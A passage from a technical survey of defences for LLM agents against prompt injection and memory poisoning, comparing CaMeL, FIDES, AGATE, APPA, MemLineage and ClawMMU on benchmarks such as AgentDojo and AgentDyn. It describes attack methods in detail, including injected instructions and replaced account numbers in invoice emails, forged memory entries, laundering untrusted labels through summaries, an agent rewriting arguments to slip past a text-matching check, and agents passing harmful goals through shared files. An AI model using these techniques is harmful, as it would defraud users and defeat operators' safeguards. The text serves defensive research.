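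To test whether a model could do the labelling, Ji and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 and human annotators label the 80 tools independently. Their agreement (Cohen's kappa) was 0.95 overall, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, but only 0.77 on sensitivity. For example, the model rated a tool that opens web pages as low sensitivity, while the humans rated it moderate because it could lead users to phishing sites. Under SEAgent's rules, that one label can determine whether a call is allowed, so Ji and colleagues had people correct the model's labels before the tests.

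Writing rules with a model is cheap. In *ActPlane* (2026), agents translated 607 written policies into rules for an operating system for $0.028 per policy, or about $17 in total. The paper estimates that an engineer's work costs roughly $11 per rule. All the translations compiled, and only two needed a second attempt, but compiling shows only that the rules were grammatically valid. To check their meaning, two language-model agents reviewed all the policies, and people reviewed a random 100. The cost comparison leaves out this human review.

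A valid rule can still grant too much access. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) examined rules that a model wrote directly from a description. The necessary condition was missing from 60% of the policies that depended on ownership and 44% of those that depended on a record's status. In one typical error, permission for "the assigned nurse" became permission for every nurse. In the supplier system, a similar error could turn "the Executor may make changes that the Validator has approved" into "the Executor may make changes". Ordinary tasks would still succeed, so the error might go unnoticed until an attack.

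More elaborate methods also check the rules. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) has one model draft rules and another criticise them. On MedAgentBench, a benchmark of medical tasks, the resulting rules covered substantially more of the written policy than earlier hand-coded rules. *ActGov* (2026) uses records of legitimate tasks to find rules that are too strict and records of successful attacks to find missing ones. A solver then checks the rules against fixed security requirements, and an administrator has to approve them. These checks can find contradictions and known gaps, but they cannot supply a requirement that nobody stated. *ToolGuardian* (2026) similarly notes of its own rules that "determinism is not the same as correctness".

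Correct rules can also lose their meaning on the way to the tool. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, give the example of a user who allows an agent to send one summary to one person. If the system turns this into a credential for sending mail, the mail service can verify the credential perfectly and still deliver the summary to someone else. They require that

effects the software allows ⊆ effects the user approved.

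In a team of agents, permissions that are safe separately may not be safe together. Zhou and Zhang describe a user who authorises one purchase and an agent that passes the task to two helpers, each with permission to buy one item. Both helpers obey their limits, but the user ends up with two items. To prevent this, the system needs a shared record in which a helper reserves the purchase before making it.

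Narrow permissions can considerably limit the damage from a compromised agent. In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) simulated 2,000 random delegations. A compromised helper could reach 1.5 actions on average when it had permissions only for its task, but all 8,100 when it had a bearer credential, which gives whoever holds it all of its permissions. The size of this gap depends on how many actions the simulation includes. Dantuluri and Sundi also work for VotalAI, which sells a product built on these principles. The simulation starts with the narrow permissions already defined, although deciding what each helper needs is the hard part.

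The rules also need maintenance after deployment. When SEAgent asks a user about a call, the user can block it, allow it once or choose "always allow this pattern". The last choice creates a permanent exception that takes priority over the general rules, so a user who is tired of prompts can gradually remove the protection.

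## Tool-use benchmarks: tracking where data came from

Suppose an employee asks an agent to pay an invoice emailed by a supplier, Northgate. The email should supply the amount and the account number, but it should not be able to trigger other payments. As in the supplier task, rules about which agent may call which tool cannot make this distinction. Several defences therefore track where each value came from and check that origin before a tool uses the value.

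An attacker can exploit the email by adding an instruction, such as one telling the agent to send a second payment to the attacker, or by replacing the account number. To replace the number, the attacker needs no added instruction, and the email still looks like an ordinary invoice. This attack is harder to stop because the genuine number would come from the same untrusted email.

### What AgentDojo measures

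Many studies of these defences use AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates office work, banking, travel booking and the messaging service Slack. The benchmark places malicious text in emails, files and other content the agent reads during a task. *AgentDojo* (2024) introduced it with 97 user tasks and 629 security cases, each pairing a user task with an attacker's goal. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports over 900 pairs.

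After each run, ordinary code checks the simulated environment, for example to see whether money reached the attacker. The score therefore reflects completed actions, and no language model has to judge the result. Researchers often report utility with and without an attack, alongside the attack success rate.

The attack success rate depends on the model as well as the defence. In *APPA*, Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.6 Luna without any defence on 160 AgentDojo office episodes and on 60 more that covered five families of attack. The model never followed the injected text, whereas GPT-4o followed it in 31% of cases. On a model like Luna, even a useless defence would show a 0% success rate for these attacks. The model may still be vulnerable to new wording, because its developer may have trained it on the well-known attack templates.

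### CaMeL: planning before the email is read

Debenedetti and colleagues published CaMeL in 2025. As *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes it, the design divides the work between two language models and an interpreter, a program that runs the plan. For the invoice, they would work as follows:

1. The privileged model reads only the employee's request. It writes a short program that finds Northgate's email, extracts the amount and account number, and makes one payment.
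2. The quarantined model reads the email and returns the two values. It has no tools.
3. The interpreter runs the program and records that both values came from the email. Before it calls the payment tool, it checks the call against a policy.

An instruction added to the email cannot cause a second payment, because the privileged model never sees the email and its program contains only one payment. The instruction can only make the quarantined model return a wrong value.

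A replaced account number gets as far as the policy check. Suppose the policy permits a payment to account *a* only if

sources(*a*) ⊆ {employee, supplier registry}.

The attacker's number came from the email, so the interpreter blocks the payment. It would block Northgate's genuine number for the same reason. If the policy also accepts numbers from supplier emails, both payments go through. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* cites an altered recipient address as something CaMeL stops by design, but CaMeL stops it only if the policy distrusts such addresses. The fraudulent payment file that worked against CaMeL in its original evaluation shows the same problem.

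CaMeL writes its plans in a restricted version of Python. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) warns that Python's flexible types and error handling make it hard to determine in advance where information can flow, and recommends a language designed for security. LLMbda is one such language.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark with comparable task performance. Garby and colleagues' tests without the policy checks suggest that much of this protection probably comes from planning first.

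### FIDES: hiding untrusted text from the planner

A fixed program cannot adapt to what the agent learns during a task. FIDES, which Microsoft researchers presented in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), lets a planning model choose its steps as it works and attaches integrity and confidentiality labels to the data it handles.

When the agent fetches Northgate's email, FIDES can store the text in a hidden variable and show the planner only the variable's name. The planner can have an isolated model extract the account number into a second hidden variable, which is also labelled untrusted. The planner then passes that variable to the payment tool without seeing the number. Because the planner never sees an instruction added to the email, the instruction cannot change the plan.

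If the payment policy requires a trusted account number, FIDES blocks both the replaced number and the genuine one at the payment tool. Revealing the email to the planner would not help, because the planner's context would become untrusted and the policy could then block later payments, even to accounts the employee had typed in.

The confidentiality label protects against a different mistake, which is sending information to someone who isn't allowed to see it. Suppose the agent checks the company's bank balance before paying and then writes to Northgate to confirm the payment. If only the employee may see the balance, FIDES can stop a message that includes it.

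*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* reports a modest loss of utility on AgentDojo compared with undefended agents. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes a later design, based on FIDES, that shows the planner the labels and policies so that it can plan around obstacles. According to Kravchenko and colleagues, the agent can choose to endorse untrusted data or ask a person for approval. In the invoice task, a careless endorsement would let the attacker's account number through.

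### AGATE: permission and origin as separate checks

CaMeL and FIDES keep track of where a value came from as their software carries it from step to step. AGATE was built for existing agent programs, so it has to infer a value's origin by comparing texts. In *AGATE* (September 2026), Zhang, Cheng and colleagues connected the system to DeepSeek Harness, OpenCode and OpenClaw. It examines each tool call just before the program sends it.

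One check is whether the agent has permission to make a tool call. The company that runs the agent can allow a tool in general, or limit the amounts, recipients and number of uses. A person can also approve a single call, but the approval covers only that tool with those exact arguments, so it no longer applies if the account number changes. A sentence in an email claiming that the finance director has approved a payment does not count as permission.

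AGATE separately checks where data came from. It stores fingerprints of short passages from the emails, files and web pages that the agent reads, then searches for matches in the arguments of later calls. This check still runs when the agent has permission to use the payment tool.

A ledger links successive actions by grouping requests that share a tool and target, so a second payment to the same account needs a new approval. Without the ledger, the first approval could also cover the second payment, because by default an approval lasts 30 minutes and covers three uses. The ledger records requests rather than confirmed payments, and it can miss a repeat that achieves the same result in a different way.

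In the invoice example, the origin check would trace the attacker's account number to the email and block the payment. It would also block payments to Northgate's genuine number, because that number would come from an email too. For the agent to do its job, the company would have to permit payments to accounts named in suppliers' emails. The attacker's number would then pass the origin check, and stopping the payment would depend on a limit on recipients or on a person who notices the changed number.

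The paper's 153 attack chains are attacks that Zhang and colleagues tried on agents. The collection includes both chains that agents carried out and chains they refused, so 153 is not the number of attacks that AGATE blocked. Of these, 76 are based on incidents and studies, 49 test ways of delivering an attack, and 28 fill gaps in coverage. Without AGATE, agents carried out 12 of 46 attacks (26%) when the text revealed the malicious story and 23 of 52 (44%) when the wording was routine. The two groups used different scenarios, so wording may not explain the whole difference.

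There is less evidence that AGATE itself prevents harm. It was tested in 12 scenarios with business tools such as refunds and email. On OpenCode, where AGATE could only flag calls, the agent made the call the attacker wanted in all 12 scenarios. On DeepSeek Harness, where AGATE could block calls, the agent made it in two, and one of those calls was a legitimate message to the right person. OpenCode and DeepSeek Harness are different agent programs, so blocking may not explain the whole difference.

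The other call exposed a real weakness in AGATE's text matching. A memory file falsely claimed that the user had given standing permission to permanently delete emails. AGATE blocked the agent's first deletion call because its arguments matched the file, but the agent rewrote the arguments and the next call went through. The tool was simulated, so no real emails were deleted. AGATE's design includes a step that decodes common disguises such as base64 before comparing texts, but the tests ran without it, and it would not catch a paraphrase or a translation.

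Legitimate work also triggers the origin check. AGATE blocked at least one call in six of 11 harmless file-processing scenarios. Of the eight blocks, five stopped legitimate reuse of content, two resulted from mistaken matches between file names, and one correctly applied the policy. Zhang and colleagues did not measure how many tasks failed as a result, so AGATE has no utility score to compare with those of CaMeL or FIDES.

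### AgentDyn and the dispute over cost

In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue that AgentDojo makes planning-based defences look more useful than they are. Only six of its 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan partway through. Paying a bill stored in a file, for instance, requires no change of plan, because the agent can tell from the user's request alone that it must read the file and send money.

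Their benchmark has 60 tasks in online shopping, software projects on GitHub and daily life. Tasks take 7.1 steps on average, compared with 3.5 in AgentDojo. Each contains a helpful instruction from a third party that the agent needs to follow. A version of the invoice task might send the agent to a payment page that requires a login and a one-time code from the inbox. A plan based only on the employee's request would not include those steps.

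The results date from February 2026. Each cell lists utility without an attack, followed by the attack success rate.

| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% / 37.8% | 51.7% / 20.6% | 60.0% / 11.9% | 10.0% / 11.9% |
| CaMeL | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Progent | 6.7% / 1.7% | 25.0% / 1.6% | 13.3% / 0% | 3.3% / 0.5% |
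| DRIFT | 30.0% / 0.8% | 36.7% / 1.1% | 33.3% / 3.1% | 11.7% / 5.9% |

CaMeL's attack success rate of 0% is weak evidence of security here, because an agent that completes no tasks has little opportunity to do harm. Li and colleagues attribute the zero utility to CaMeL's fixed program, but unsuitable policies could also make it fail, even where a fixed plan would work. CaMeL needs extensive policies written for each group of tasks, which is why *AutoDojo* (2026), another benchmark project, left it out of its own AgentDyn tests.

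*AutoDojo* also sorts the 60 tasks by how much the user's request leaves open: 12 leave the action open, 30 leave a parameter open (as the invoice task leaves the account number) and 18 are fully specified. One might expect a fixed plan to complete some of those 18, which makes problems with the setup more plausible but doesn't prove them, since a fully specified purchase can still require an unexpected login.

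Agents often stopped to ask for confirmation, so Li and colleagues instructed them to finish every task without asking. In an office, the employee could answer such questions. CaMeL's score of zero therefore applies to CaMeL as configured for these tests and working without help. It does not show that every system based on CaMeL would be useless.

The results for Progent and DRIFT are stronger evidence that the loss of utility is real, because both can adjust during a task. Progent updates the agent's tool permissions as it works, and DRIFT checks departures from an initial plan. With the three commercial models, agents using DRIFT still had 29% to 44% lower utility than undefended agents. Li is also the lead author of DRIFT, so a bias against that design is unlikely. Progent often blocked tools that the agent needed later, and its mistakes accumulated over long tasks.

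Tracking secrecy alone may interfere less with harmless tasks. Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026) tested FlowSeal in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*. FlowSeal labels private records by owner and checks whatever an assistant writes or shares. In one attack, an outsider created a shared document and left a section for the assistant to fill in with someone's private details. FlowSeal reduced leakage in this attack from 52.2% to 0.5%. It completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, while the best of the competing defences, which rely on prompts, completed 75.9%. The study did not cover prompt injection, so these figures do not apply to either attack on the invoice.

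### APPA and other attempts to recover utility

Most label-based defences simply block a forbidden call. APPA, the system that Kravchenko and colleagues propose, also looks for a permitted way to complete the task. It labels the agent's context with a pair (R, *t*), where R is the set of people who may receive the information and *t* is its level of trust. As in Denning's rule for combined inputs, reading new material with the label (R′, *t′*) changes the context's label to

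(R ∩ R′, min(*t*, *t′*)).

If the agent reads Northgate's email directly, its context becomes untrusted and the policy blocks the payment. No amount of further reading can fix this, since no new source raises the minimum. APPA offers other routes:

- An authority, such as a manager, approves this exact payment. The approval does not carry over to any other call.
- Approved software converts the value into a trusted one, for example by looking up Northgate's account in the supplier registry.
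- A temporary copy of the agent reads the email and returns only a fixed form, so the main agent's context stays trusted.

The form can contain numbers or choices from a closed list, but no free text. This prevents an added instruction from reaching the main agent as text, but not a replaced account number, because the attacker's number fits the form as well as Northgate's does. APPA treats the number as untrusted unless the company has decided to trust values from this form. A closed list of registered accounts would keep the attacker's number out, but it would also exclude new suppliers.

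Kravchenko and colleagues tested APPA on AgentThreatBench, an existing set of 24 tasks, and on Bench-Corp, a set of 20 office scenarios that they designed to exercise APPA's mechanisms. In the 2026 results below, the system prompt encouraged agents to follow instructions found in data. Each cell gives utility, then attack success rate.

| Benchmark and model | No enforcement | APPA | FIDES-based policy |
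|---|---|---|---|
| AgentThreatBench, GPT-5.6 Luna | 85.0% / 50.0% | 70.0% / 0% | 60.8% / 25.0% |
| AgentThreatBench, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 97.5% / 66.7% | 69.2% / 0% | 74.2% / 30.0% |
| AgentThreatBench, Gemini 3.7 Flash | 95.0% / 40.0% | 76.7% / 0% | 64.2% / 30.8% |
| Bench-Corp, GPT-5.6 Luna | 91% / 35% | 89% / 0% | 36% / 34% |
| Bench-Corp, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 92% / 38% | 89% / 0% | 38% / 35% |
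| Bench-Corp, Gemini 3.7 Flash | 92% / 30% | 91% / 0% | 45% / 26% |

APPA reduced utility by one to three percentage points on Bench-Corp and by 15 to 28 points on AgentThreatBench, which Kravchenko and colleagues did not design. Scoring may explain part of the larger drop, because some tasks required an exact phrase and protected agents got credit only for answers delivered through a particular tool. Even so, AgentThreatBench is the better guide to how APPA would perform on tasks its designers had not planned for.

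Much of APPA's utility comes from its temporary copies and suggested remedies. With GPT-5.6 Luna on Bench-Corp, APPA completed 88% of tasks, compared with 56.5% without temporary copies and 35% without suggested remedies. No attack succeeded in any of these versions.

The comparison with FIDES is less informative because Kravchenko and colleagues built the FIDES-based policies themselves, without several rules that Bench-Corp tests, such as sending a message only once or only to an exact recipient. A more detailed FIDES policy might have stopped many of these attacks. They also did not run APPA on AgentDyn, so APPA's results do not show whether label tracking can handle the tasks on which CaMeL scored zero.

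In *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) tries to recover utility by releasing single values, much as PACT checks each argument separately. Trusted code could validate an account number from the email and release it for the account field of one payment. The same release could not mark the payment as approved or trigger a second one. In 400 coding episodes, the system completed 231 tasks safely (58%), and no unauthorised value, effect or call got past the check. In the invoice example, a validator that checked only the number's format would accept the attacker's account.

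### What the benchmarks leave out

AgentDojo and AgentDyn mostly test one agent at a time, so a high score does not show that labels survive handoffs between agents. In the four-agent supplier system, a web page's untrusted label would have to survive the Researcher's summary and the Validator's approval for the Executor to use it. APPA's temporary copies come closer to such a handoff, but a single system controls both the copy and the main agent.

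The tasks are also short. Even AgentDyn's average of 7.1 steps leaves little time for labels to accumulate or for mistaken permissions to add up, as they did with Progent. Neither benchmark follows a poisoned memory from one session to the next. AgentThreatBench does include memory poisoning. APPA completed only 146 of 300 such episodes, though more than half of the failures came from three tasks that required an exact phrase. The protected agent never wrote to memory in these episodes, so the results don't show whether APPA would keep a new entry's label intact.

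Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, found no benchmark in their catalogue that evaluates the complete chain from sources to actions. They also distinguish between information that influenced an action and information that justifies it. For example, an account number injected into an email can influence a payment without justifying it. In *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis*, She, Liang and Kang (2026) present ProvenanceGuard, which uses a language model to check whether each argument follows from the request or from earlier results. It targets an agent's unintentional mistakes, and the attacker's account number could pass the check because it appears in the email.

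Few of the tests involve attackers who know the defence. *AgentDojo* describes its attacks as relatively simple, and AgentDyn uses a generic template that marks the malicious instruction as important. An attacker who knew the company used CaMeL would leave out instructions and replace only the account number. Against AGATE, the attacker could try to make the agent rewrite the number so that it no longer matched the email. Against APPA, the attacker would choose a false value that fits the permitted form. Zhang and colleagues list tests against informed attackers as future work for AGATE.

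## Tests of protected memory: signed entries, derivation records and access checks

An entry in an agent's memory can go wrong at several stages. An attacker may get false text stored, or the agent may obscure the text's source when summarising it. Later, the agent may retrieve the entry for the wrong user, pass it to other agents, or act on it. When someone deletes the entry, notes based on it may remain.

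*Memlineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) signs every memory entry and records which earlier entries it came from. *ClawMMU* (Hu, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2026) proposes checking labels in the software that runs the agent, much as an operating system checks a program's access to memory. *Collaborative Memory* (Rezazadeh, Li and colleagues, 2025) controls which users and agents can read which entries as permissions change.

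| Step | What can go wrong | Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | someone forges or alters an entry | MemLineage's signatures and log |
| Summarising | a note loses its untrusted origin | MemLineage's derivation graph; ClawMMU's inheritance rule |
| Retrieving | an agent reads an entry that belongs to another user or task | Collaborative Memory's permissions; ClawMMU's owner and scope labels |
| Sharing | a private entry reaches people who may not see its sources | Collaborative Memory's separate stores, in part |
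| Acting | an untrusted value ends up in a payment or command | MemLineage's gate; ClawMMU's argument check |
| Deleting | notes based on the deleted entry survive | ClawMMU's revocation counters |

### Writing: what a signature proves

In MemLineage, every principal allowed to write to memory has a private key. The writer signs the whole entry, including its text, its trust label and the list of earlier entries it was derived from. Before the agent reads an entry, the software checks the signature against a registry of public keys and discards the entry if the check fails.

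A valid signature proves that the holder of the key wrote the entry and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the entry is true. If the Researcher copies a false account number from a website into a signed note, the signature is still valid.

Ouyang and Hou's main test shows this gap. They ran three attacks against an undefended memory, a memory with only signatures and the log, and the full system.

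| Attack | No defence | Signatures and log only | Full MemLineage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned entry from a writer with no registered key | succeeds | blocked | blocked |
| Poisoned entry stored under the agent's own key | succeeds | succeeds | blocked |
| False claim that enters through the agent's own summary | succeeds | succeeds | blocked |

A script played both the attacker and the agent, with no language model involved, so each cell records one fixed outcome rather than a success rate. Repeating the test 1,000 times gave identical results. The test confirms that the code follows its rules, but it cannot show how often these attacks would succeed against a real agent, or whether the software would record the right ancestry for what a real model writes.

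Signatures alone don't reveal that someone has removed an entry. For that, MemLineage keeps an append-only Merkle log, which reduces all entries to one short fingerprint called the root. Let *a*, *b* and *c* be the fingerprints of three signed entries, and H a function that turns any data into a fingerprint of fixed length. The root is then

H(H(*a*, *b*), *c*).

Altering or removing any of the three changes the root, so anyone who kept the old root can detect this. To delete an entry, the software adds a record called a tombstone, which names the entry and gives a reason. The original fingerprint stays in the log. MemLineage keeps the root on the machine that runs the agent. Agents on several machines would have to agree on a common root, which Ouyang and Hou have not tested.

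### Summarising: a three-entry example

Suppose the memory of a payments agent contains these entries:

| Entry | Text | Origin | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Northgate's new account number is 7731 | an email from outside | 3 (external) |
| B | Pay Northgate on the first of each month | the employee | 0 (trusted) |
| C | On the first, pay Northgate at account 7731 | the agent's summary of A and B | to be calculated |

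A higher label means less trust. Between the two extremes, 1 stands for material derived from trusted entries and 2 for material derived from untrusted ones. MemLineage records A and B as the parents of C and gives each link a weight *w* between 0 and 1 for the parent's influence. Only links above a threshold τ count, and C takes the highest label among the parents that remain:

label(C) = max { label(*p*) : *p* is a parent of C and *w*(*p*, C) > τ }

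Suppose the threshold τ is 0.3 and B has a weight of 0.9. If A has a weight of 0.5, both parents count and C gets the label max(3, 0) = 3. When the agent later tries to pay account 7731, the gate blocks the payment, even though C has a valid signature. If A has a weight of only 0.2, only B counts, C gets the label 0, and the payment goes through. External weights of 0.5 and 0.2 had these effects in Ouyang and Hou's scripted tests. MemLineage also labels an entry as trusted if no parent exceeds the threshold, and Ouyang and Hou acknowledge that this is the most permissive choice.

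Much depends on how the weights are set. The simplest method gives everything the agent retrieved a weight of 1. It misses no recorded parent but marks a lot of harmless material as untrusted. A second method asks another language model to score each parent's influence. A third estimates influence from the model's internal attention values. Most commercial models don't expose these values, and Ouyang and Hou leave the evaluation of this method to future work.

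A model's scores may fall as a claim passes through repeated summaries. Ouyang and Hou assumed that link *k* in a chain has a weight of 0.9 × 0.7^(*k* − 1), which gives 0.90, 0.63, 0.44, 0.31 and 0.22. With a threshold of 0.3, the untrusted label survives four summaries and disappears at the fifth. Their theorem guarantees that the label reaches the end of a chain in which every link exceeds the threshold, so it does not cover this chain. Raising the threshold makes the problem worse because the label disappears sooner. The weights came from a script, so nobody yet knows how fast a real judge's scores would fall.

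Stricter settings closed these gaps in the scripted tests. One refuses any sensitive action based on an entry without recorded parents. According to Ouyang and Hou's own analysis, it would also block a legitimate email that the user had told the agent to remember, because a direct instruction has no parents either.

### Acting: the gate and the tests with live models

The gate applies only to sensitive actions, so the agent may still use entry C to answer a question about Northgate. Before a payment, the gate checks which entries supplied the arguments. The rules can differ by argument. For example, the rule for the account number might allow it to come from a trusted bill but not from an email.

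In 13 scripted cases that mixed trusted and untrusted material, this approach blocked every value from the attacker and completed nine of the legitimate actions. A cruder gate that refused whenever anything untrusted was present completed none. Verifying and labelling eight retrieved entries took only about 0.7 milliseconds.

Ouyang and Hou also ran small tests with live models. In one, an agent summarised an outside vendor's document and retrieved only the summary in a later session. Without a defence, GPT-5.3-Codex carried out the attacker's action in 5 of 20 trials, and GPT-5.4-mini did so in 2 of 10. With MemLineage, neither model did, but with so few trials the true rates could be as high as 16% for GPT-5.3-Codex and 28% for GPT-5.4-mini (the upper ends of the 95% confidence intervals). GPT-5.2 never attempted the action, even without a defence.

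They also tested the gate on six banking cases from AgentDojo, using a model from the same Codex line. Each cell shows how many attacks succeeded, followed by how many legitimate tasks the agent completed, both out of six.

| Response to an untrusted value | Standard attack | Agent set up to trust records in tool output |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 1 / 2 | 6 / 2 |
| Refuse the call | 0 / 4 | 0 / 2 |
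| Remove the untrusted text and retry | 0 / 4 | 0 / 4 |
| Substitute a trusted value | 0 / 5 | 0 / 4 |

The paper's discussion gives two completed tasks for refusing calls under the standard attack, which is inconsistent with the four reported elsewhere in the paper. Removing the text and retrying was also wasteful, because the model kept trying to make the forbidden payment. In the permissive setting, the gate blocked 31 calls, compared with four when it could substitute a trusted value.

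Substitution did well partly because the correct bill came from the benchmark's own answer key. A company would need an equally reliable source, such as invoices delivered through its bank. Since AgentDojo's tasks don't span sessions, these runs tested the gate but not the derivation record.

### MemLineage and the three laundering channels

Louck's benchmark evidence against MemLineage comes from testing a stand-in for its derivation rule. Together, the two papers support a different conclusion for each channel.

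For self-summarization, the stand-in assumes that a paraphrase breaks the link to the web page, so the note counts as trusted. In MemLineage, this depends on the settings. If every retrieved entry is a parent with a weight of 1, rewording cannot remove the link, but if a model scores the links, an attacker can plant text that makes it give a low score. Ouyang and Hou send the text to this model as quoted data, which reduces the risk but, they concede, does not eliminate it.

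The automatic recording of parents may have another gap. As Ouyang and Hou describe it, the software keeps the results of the latest memory search and records them as parents of the next entry. If an agent retrieved A, searched again and then wrote C, the software would apparently not record A as a parent of C, even though A was still in the agent's context.

Trusted-tool echo is the most serious weakness. When the company's ticket system returns a supplier's message, the ticket system's signature is genuine, and if the output gets a trusted label, the supplier never appears in the graph. Ouyang and Hou's threat model treats output from approved tools as only semi-trusted, but none of the four labels matches that description. One of their scripted attacks can enter through a tool, but the script labels the planted entry as untrusted from the start, so it doesn't test what happens when the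 label is wrong. Like the stricter derivation rule that Louck tested, MemLineage would probably fail wherever a tool's output counts as trusted regardless of its content.

Manufactured corroboration should not work against MemLineage, because ten copies of a false claim are ten external entries, and the highest label among them is still 3. Louck's stand-in also blocked all of these attacks.

Another of Louck's results has little bearing on MemLineage. In a reproduction of the Trojan Hippo attack, data theft succeeded in 78% of runs both with the derivation rule and without any defence. Louck explains that the rule failed because the attacker's address did not conflict with any value in a trusted registry. MemLineage's gate checks ancestry rather than looking for such conflicts, so it would refuse an address from an external entry as long as the label had survived.

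### ClawMMU: checks below the application

Each time a program accesses memory, the processor's memory management unit (MMU) checks whether the program has permission to use that page, regardless of what the data mean. Hu and colleagues want a similar monitor in the harness, the software that runs the model and manages its memory, so that each application does not need its own protection.

Every piece of memory would carry a label that names its owner, the tasks and sessions that may use it, its sources, and its authority, meaning what it can justify. Web pages and tool results get the lowest authority, called Evidence, which the model may read but not act on. The user's messages get the highest. The monitor would check the label at four points, which Hu and colleagues illustrate with a forged invoice:

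1. When the invoice enters the agent's context, the monitor labels it Evidence because a tool fetched it, whatever the invoice claims about itself.
2. When the agent stores a summary, the summary takes the lowest authority among its inputs and lists all their sources.
3. When the agent retrieves the summary weeks later, the monitor checks whether the owner has revoked any source in the meantime.
4. When the agent tries to pay, the monitor traces the account number to the invoice and refuses unless the owner approves.

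Unlike MemLineage, this design has no weights, so a low score cannot erase the invoice's influence, but the owner will probably have to approve more actions. The design treats the model as an input of the lowest authority, because injected text can steer what it writes. Even an accurate note of the employee's instructions is therefore only Evidence. In the four-agent supplier system, the Validator's approval would also be Evidence, and the Executor could not rely on it without the owner's consent. Hu and colleagues list where to place authority in multi-agent systems as an open problem.

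A reviewer also has to mark which of each tool's arguments the monitor must check and which may come from anywhere. If the reviewer marks a payment's account number as safe to take from anywhere, the forged-invoice attack succeeds. Hu and colleagues regard such mistakes as the main remaining risk. Permissions granted in advance, such as paying the rent every month, apply only if no untrusted content has entered the context, so an agent that had just read its email would have to ask again.

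Nobody has built ClawMMU yet, so there are no results. Hu and colleagues plan to test it with AgentDojo, InjecAgent and an attack that plants dormant memories, and to measure how often the owner has to approve an action.

### Sharing: when a private entry becomes common property

Rezazadeh and colleagues represent permissions as bipartite graphs, whose links connect nodes of different kinds, such as users and agents. The links can change over time. The system has a private store, where each entry is visible only to the user it came from, and a shared store.

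Suppose Anna, a buyer, has a private entry that Northgate will accept a 12% discount, which her agent learned from a confidential contract. If the system promotes the entry to the shared store, colleagues who may not read the contract can learn its most important term. To prevent this, the system has to remember the entry's sources and compare them with each reader's current permissions. User *u* should be able to read entry *m* at time *t* only if

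sources(*m*) ⊆ permitted(*u*, *t*).

If Anna's colleague Ben loses access to contracts on Friday, this rule also hides the entry from him that day. It hides a note that his agent wrote on Thursday only if the note lists the contract among its sources.

Promoting a false entry to the shared store also makes it more dangerous. A false account number in Anna's private store can mislead her agent, but once promoted, it can mislead every agent that serves the purchasing department.

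The move to shared memory therefore needs its own check. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes two systems that have one. MAPLE-Guard, which shares two authors with the survey, checks the original write, the move to shared memory and any later use by another agent. Zep Agent Skills applies a similar idea to procedures that agents learn from experience. When one group publishes a procedure to another, the records of past runs show why the agent learned it, but the receiving group still has to decide whether its own agents may run it.

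Retrieval needs protection even when no entries are promoted. In MemLeak, a study with synthetic users cited by Lin and colleagues, searches of a common pool returned other people's entries. Separating the stores, filtering by owner or checking the owner of each result could stop this. *AIM* (2026) builds the restriction into the search index, so that other users' searches cannot return a private entry. This is safer than relying on a model not to disclose the entry, but it works only if the system has correctly classified the entry as private. *AIM* found no existing benchmark for that classification.

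*MAP-Graph* (2026) filters entries by what the current task permits, scores them by multiplying values along their ancestry, and checks again before an action. If each step had a value of 0.8, an entry three steps from its source would score 0.8³, or about 0.51. A longer chain would then make an entry less trusted. In MemLineage, by contrast, a long chain with falling weights can make an untrusted entry look trusted.

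Agents can also share information outside the memory system. Lin and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers instructed agents to pursue harmful goals, which the agents could store for a later agent to pursue. When the researchers switched off the memory tool, some agents passed the goals on through shared files. Protected memory therefore has to include any file that one agent can write and another can read.

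### Deleting: what a poisoned entry leaves behind

Suppose the employee discovers that entry A, the email with Northgate's supposed new account number, was fraudulent. Deleting A leaves C, the agent's payment note, in place. MemLineage's graph can show that C came from A, but Hu and colleagues point out that neither MemLineage nor TMA-NM revokes derived entries.

ClawMMU would do so with counters. Each source has a counter that starts at zero and rises by one whenever the owner revokes or corrects the source. A derived entry stores the values that its sources' counters had when the agent wrote it. Entry *m* stays valid only if

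stored(*s*, *m*) = current(*s*) for every source *s* of *m*.

C recorded A's counter as 0. After the revocation, the counter is 1, so C fails the check. The software does not have to search caches and backups for copies, because every copy fails when an agent tries to use it. The current counters are kept outside the backups, so restoring an old backup cannot make C valid again. However, the check does not erase C, and the monitor treats it as newly arrived content. The agent can apparently still read the false number, but cannot use it in a payment without approval.

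Revocation also cannot undo actions that the agent has already taken. If the owner approves the payment on Monday and reports the email as fraudulent on Tuesday, the counters prevent the next payment but do not reverse the first. Hu and colleagues do not resolve this case. To repair the damage, the company would need a record of every action that relied on the email, and then the bank's cooperation.

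Deleting all descendants can destroy a lot of useful memory. LinEra, another system in the survey by Lin and colleagues, uses encryption to make the protected contents of all recorded descendants unreadable. It treats everything the agent could see while writing an entry as a source of that entry. Its developers deleted 1% of the turns in ten long conversations, then measured how much derived memory disappeared and how well the agent could still answer questions. They scored the answers using F1, which reflects their overlap with the correct answers.

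| How the agent wrote its memories | Derived memories lost | F1 before and after |
|---|---|---|
| One summary per session | 73.0% | 27.8 → 13.8 |
| One summary per four turns | 3.8% | 31.8 → 30.7 |

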